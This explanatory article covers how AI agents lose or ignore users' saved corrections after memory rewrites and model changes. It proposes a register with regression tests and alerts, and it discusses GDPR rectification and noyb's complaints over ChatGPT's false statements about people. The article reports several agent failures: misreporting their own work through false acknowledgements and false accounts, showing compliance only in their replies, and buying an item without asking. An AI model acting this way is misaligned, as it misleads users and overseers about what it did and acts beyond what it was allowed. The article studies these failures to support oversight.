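When GPT-4o-mini took over notes that GPT-6 Luna had been managing, the agent lost an extra 18 percentage points of its stored facts. The reverse switch saved 21 points. But a newer model can also lose more facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a condensed summary from Haiku 4.5, the agent lost an extra 64 points because Haiku 5.5 condensed more aggressively. Search-based and other retrieval systems lost at most an extra 3 points.

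The effects varied a lot between histories. For a plain running summary passed from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-4o-mini, the extra loss averaged 24 points with a standard deviation of 50, so some histories probably lost most of their facts and others none. One successful upgrade therefore doesn't mean the next will be safe. The experiment also kept the model that reads the memory fixed, while a real upgrade often changes it.

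#### Questions hide some of the decline

Zhu and colleagues also turned their questions into tasks, such as asking the agent to draft an email to the user's nutritionist instead of asking who the nutritionist was. From the earliest sessions, accuracy was lower on the tasks than on the questions, and most of the failed drafts still looked complete. Some left out the name or used a placeholder, and others used the wrong name. Only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the name.

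An operator with access to the logs can find the stage at which a correction failed by substituting correct outputs stage by stage, as Jiang and colleagues did. They first gave the agent a perfect search of its own memory, then the relevant passages from the original conversations.

AgingBench is a limited guide to deployed products because its histories are artificial, most of its models are small or inexpensive, and it measures time in sessions rather than months. Its percentages are less useful than the overall pattern, which is a reason to retest old corrections after memory rewrites and model changes.

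### A register of corrections, with a test for each

Software teams already have a way to catch old mistakes that come back. A regression test checks that something that used to work still works, and the team reruns it after every change. The same approach works for corrections:

1. Record each correction in a register, with the date, the user's words, its scope, the old and new behavior, and its status.
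2. Write two tests for it, one where the correction applies and one where it doesn't.
3. Run both in a new session soon after the agent saves the correction.
4. Rerun them after the system rewrites its memory, after a change to the model, adapter, ranker or agent software, and on a regular schedule.
5. Show the user what the system stored and each time it used it.
6. Raise an alert when a user repeats a correction.

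For the pnpm correction, the first test could ask the agent to add a date picker in a fresh copy of the repository. The agent passes if the pnpm version record changes and no npm record appears. The second test makes the same request in a repository that uses npm. Both tests should run on a copy of the agent's memory, as in the protocol described earlier, so that they don't serve as reminders.

Ordinary code should check the results wherever it can. Advani had language models judge whether agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof, whereas a script that looks for an npm version record doesn't rely on the agent's message.

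The register should be kept outside the agent's memory, so that a faulty memory rewrite can't delete both a correction and the record of it. The agent also can't be relied on to count corrections. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy at counting how many values a frequently changed detail had held fell to near zero as the number of values grew, even with the full history in context. An agent may therefore be unable to tell whether a user is making a correction for the second time or the sixth.

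Someone who uses a commercial assistant can do a small version of this by hand. They can list the five corrections that matter most and try each one in a new chat once a month and after an announced model update, which takes a few minutes.

#### What to show the user

Users should see the exact text the system saves, since it may differ from what they said or agreed to. In one case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors. The user changed the subject and asked about a passport, but LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's preference. All four tested agents later bought an audiobook on that basis without asking. A short notice when the preference was saved would have given the user a chance to object.

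The system can also show users when it applies a correction. A message such as "Used pnpm because of your correction on March 3" lets the user confirm that a rule works or notice that it was applied in the wrong repository. The software should generate these messages from its logs, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Regression tests are still necessary because an agent can access a correction without following it.

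#### When to raise an alert

A repeated correction is the clearest sign of failure that a user can give without running a test, but users often repeat themselves less explicitly, with a remark such as "are you sure about npm?" *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents working with simulated users, counts an explicit correction as 1 and a nudge that only implies doubt as 0.2. A monitoring system could use these weights and raise an alert after one explicit repeat or five nudges about the same rule. The threshold would need tuning, since *SWE-Together* designed the weights to compare agents, not to detect relapses.

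The alert should also record where the user repeated the correction. If the user asks for pnpm again in the same repository, the first correction probably failed. If they ask in a different repository, they may want the rule to apply more broadly.

#### An example with 50 corrections

Suppose a team's register holds 50 corrections. Over a month, 30 of them come up again, the agent violates 10 of those, and users repeat 6 of the 10. The repeat rate among the corrections that came up is 6 out of 30, or 20%. This is lower than the true violation rate of 33% because users missed or ignored four violations.

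The team then runs the regression tests for all 50, and 15 fail. They include the ten violated corrections and five that hadn't come up. The team sorts them as follows:

| Kind of failure | Corrections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | 4 | The memory never contained the correction |
| Stored but unused | 5 | The note is in memory, but the agent has never passed the test |
| Relapse | 3 | The agent passed last month's test |
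| Visible compliance only | 3 | The reply is right, but the changed files are wrong |

Users had reported only 6 of these 15 failures. The team should run the tests a second time before repairing anything. An agent that randomly followed each correction 70% of the time would also fail about 15 of 50 tests, but only four or five of those 15 would fail again. If all 15 fail again, the problem is specific to those corrections.

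In the second month, 30 corrections come up again and users repeat only 3. The repeat rate has halved, which looks like progress. But the repeat rate is the product of two others:

repeat rate = violation rate × share of violations that users object to

In the first month, the repeat rate was the 33% violation rate times the 60% objection rate, or 20%. The second month's 10% could mean that violations fell to 17% while users still objected to 60% of them, or that violations rose to 50% and users objected to only 20% of them. The repeat rate can't distinguish these cases, but the regression tests can, because they don't depend on users complaining.

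### What silent failure means for oversight

Users who supervise an agent rely partly on being able to correct it. If their corrections silently fail to change what the agent does, they have less control than it seems, though they can still stop the agent, undo its work or take away its permissions.

There is good evidence that feedback matters within a session. Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 problems in coding sessions. The conversation showed a resolution for only 9.33% of them, partly because users seldom report that a fix worked. Of those resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer objected, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself unprompted. Most problems led only to wasted effort and lost trust, but Tang and colleagues warn that this depends on developers catching mistakes early. When command-line agents did cause damage, 7.8% of it affected systems outside the project,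 compared with 1.6% for agents in code editors. Tang and colleagues doubt that constant review will remain practical as agents do more work in the background.

Lasting corrections would reduce the need for constant review. A user who has told an agent to ask before deleting files may reasonably give it more freedom afterward. If the correction silently failed, the user has granted that freedom because of a rule the agent doesn't have. This is an inference from how people normally delegate, but it is a strong reason to enforce rules about irreversible actions with permissions instead of relying on the agent's memory.

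#### Do false acknowledgements make users check less?

A user who reads "noted, I'll use pnpm from now on" will probably check the next few installs less carefully, though none of the evidence here tests this directly. Advani's language-model judges rated conversations as more complete when the agent confidently said it had finished, whether or not it had succeeded, but people may be harder to fool.

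Some users do keep checking. In the most common type of session in *SWE-chat*, the user had a stable goal and meticulously corrected the agent's output. Users pushed back in 41% of turns. But they were developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, and may have been more attentive than most. The data also don't compare users who had received a false acknowledgement with users who hadn't.

#### Do users stop correcting?

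Users who see no effect from their corrections may stop making them, though this too is an inference. Someone who has asked for pnpm three times may decide it is quicker to fix the command by hand, and the agent's developers would then see one fewer complaint.

Tang and colleagues found that the rate of visible problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of developers' explicit constraints and false reports by agents made up a growing share of the problems that remained. Agents improved a lot during that time, which probably explains much of the decline. But it is hard to rule out that developers also objected to a smaller share of problems, because the count includes only problems they objected to in the conversation.

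If users do give up, a company that trains on their reactions loses information exactly where its agent has been failing, and might even count their silence as satisfaction. Even if only some users give up, the moderate drop in complaints can hide a rise in errors, as the example with 50 corrections shows. A company therefore shouldn't treat falling complaints as evidence of better behavior without an independent test.

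### A refused correction is different from a lost one

One objection to this monitoring is that some corrections should not last. In interviews reported in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who used AI companions complained about information that stayed active too long, such as a cold from weeks earlier. One said that if the AI had to remember a temporary mood at all, a week would be enough. Agents can also turn a passing remark into a lasting trait. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user mentioned anxiety or trouble with numbers in an unrelated chat, five models then wrote notes, and between 78% and 100% of those notes recorded the remark.

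Users can also be wrong, as the experiments with saved false claims showed. An agent that declines to adopt a correction such as "tests are a waste of time, stop running them" may be serving the user well, so a perfect persistence score would be a bad goal.

But the same interviews include a case of the opposite problem. One person's role-play had moved forward by two years and the character's grades had improved, yet the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. The AI had failed to keep the change, though nobody had decided to reject it.

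Refusing a correction and losing one can look the same from the outside, because the agent carries on as before in both cases. A lost correction needs a repair, while a refused one needs an explanation so that the user can argue, rephrase the request or use another tool. If a team mistakes a refusal for a loss, it may train a harmful rule into the agent. With the opposite mistake, it can excuse any failure as good judgment and never fix it.

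The register should therefore give each correction a status, such as active, refused, expired or replaced, and the system should set that status at the time of the decision. A reason that the agent offers only after a failure is weak evidence, since agents often give false accounts of their work. The test also depends on the status: a refused correction passes if the original behavior continues and the user received a reason, and an expired one passes if the agent has stopped applying it. An active correction that the agent no longer follows is lost, regardless of what the agent says about it.

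### The legal duty to correct personal data

European law already makes a similar distinction for personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "controllers", the organizations that decide why and how to use someone's data. CNPD's *CHAPTER III*, the text of these rights on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority, contains the main duties:

- **Article 16** gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay".
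- **Article 12(3)** requires the controller to tell the person within one month what it has done about the request. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests, but it has to explain the delay within the first month.
- **Article 12(4)** covers refusals. A controller that doesn't act has to give its reasons within a month and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court.
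- **Article 18(1)(a)** lets people restrict the use of data while the controller checks a disputed fact.
- **Article 19** requires the controller to pass the correction on to others who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The one-month limit applies to answering the person, and it doesn't let the controller leave a known error in place for a month. The right also has exceptions. *The right to rectification*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, notes that Irish law balances it against freedom of expression and information.

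Most corrections to a coding agent fall outside these rules because details such as a repository's package manager, unlike a user's new home address, normally aren't personal data. The GDPR also doesn't specify a test of whether a correction changed the system's behavior. A company could correct the address in a memory store while its assistant continues to suggest restaurants near the old one. Regulators would have to decide whether that satisfies the law, but the user would still be getting the wrong suggestions.

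#### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that test how these duties apply to a model's false statements. Both concern what ChatGPT told people about a named person, not a correction a user saved in ChatGPT's memory.

In the first case, according to Fortune (2024), noyb's founder, Max Schrems, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* argues that inaccurate answers may be tolerable in homework but not in data about individuals. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the group complained to the Austrian regulator on April 29, 2024. The regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then decided in September that it didn't have sole jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed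 the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's cases, still showed it as pending in October 2026, almost two and a half years after filing.

The second complaint concerns a much more damaging error. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two sons and trying to kill a third. The answer also included true details, including his hometown and the number of his children. noyb complained to Norway's regulator on March 20, 2025, and asked it to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025, and the case was still pending in late November 2026.

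OpenAI has updated its model since Holmen asked the question, but noyb has continued with the complaint. The requested remedy is hard to verify, like any correction to a model's weights, because a model that no longer gives the false answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" might still give it when the question is worded differently, or after a later update. To check, a regulator would need something like a regression test, with many phrasings and repeated runs.

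It is also unresolved whether the law applies at all. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Jansen and Meyerdierks argue that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A murder conviction presented with the man's real name and hometown appears factual.

Enforcement has had little effect so far. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.
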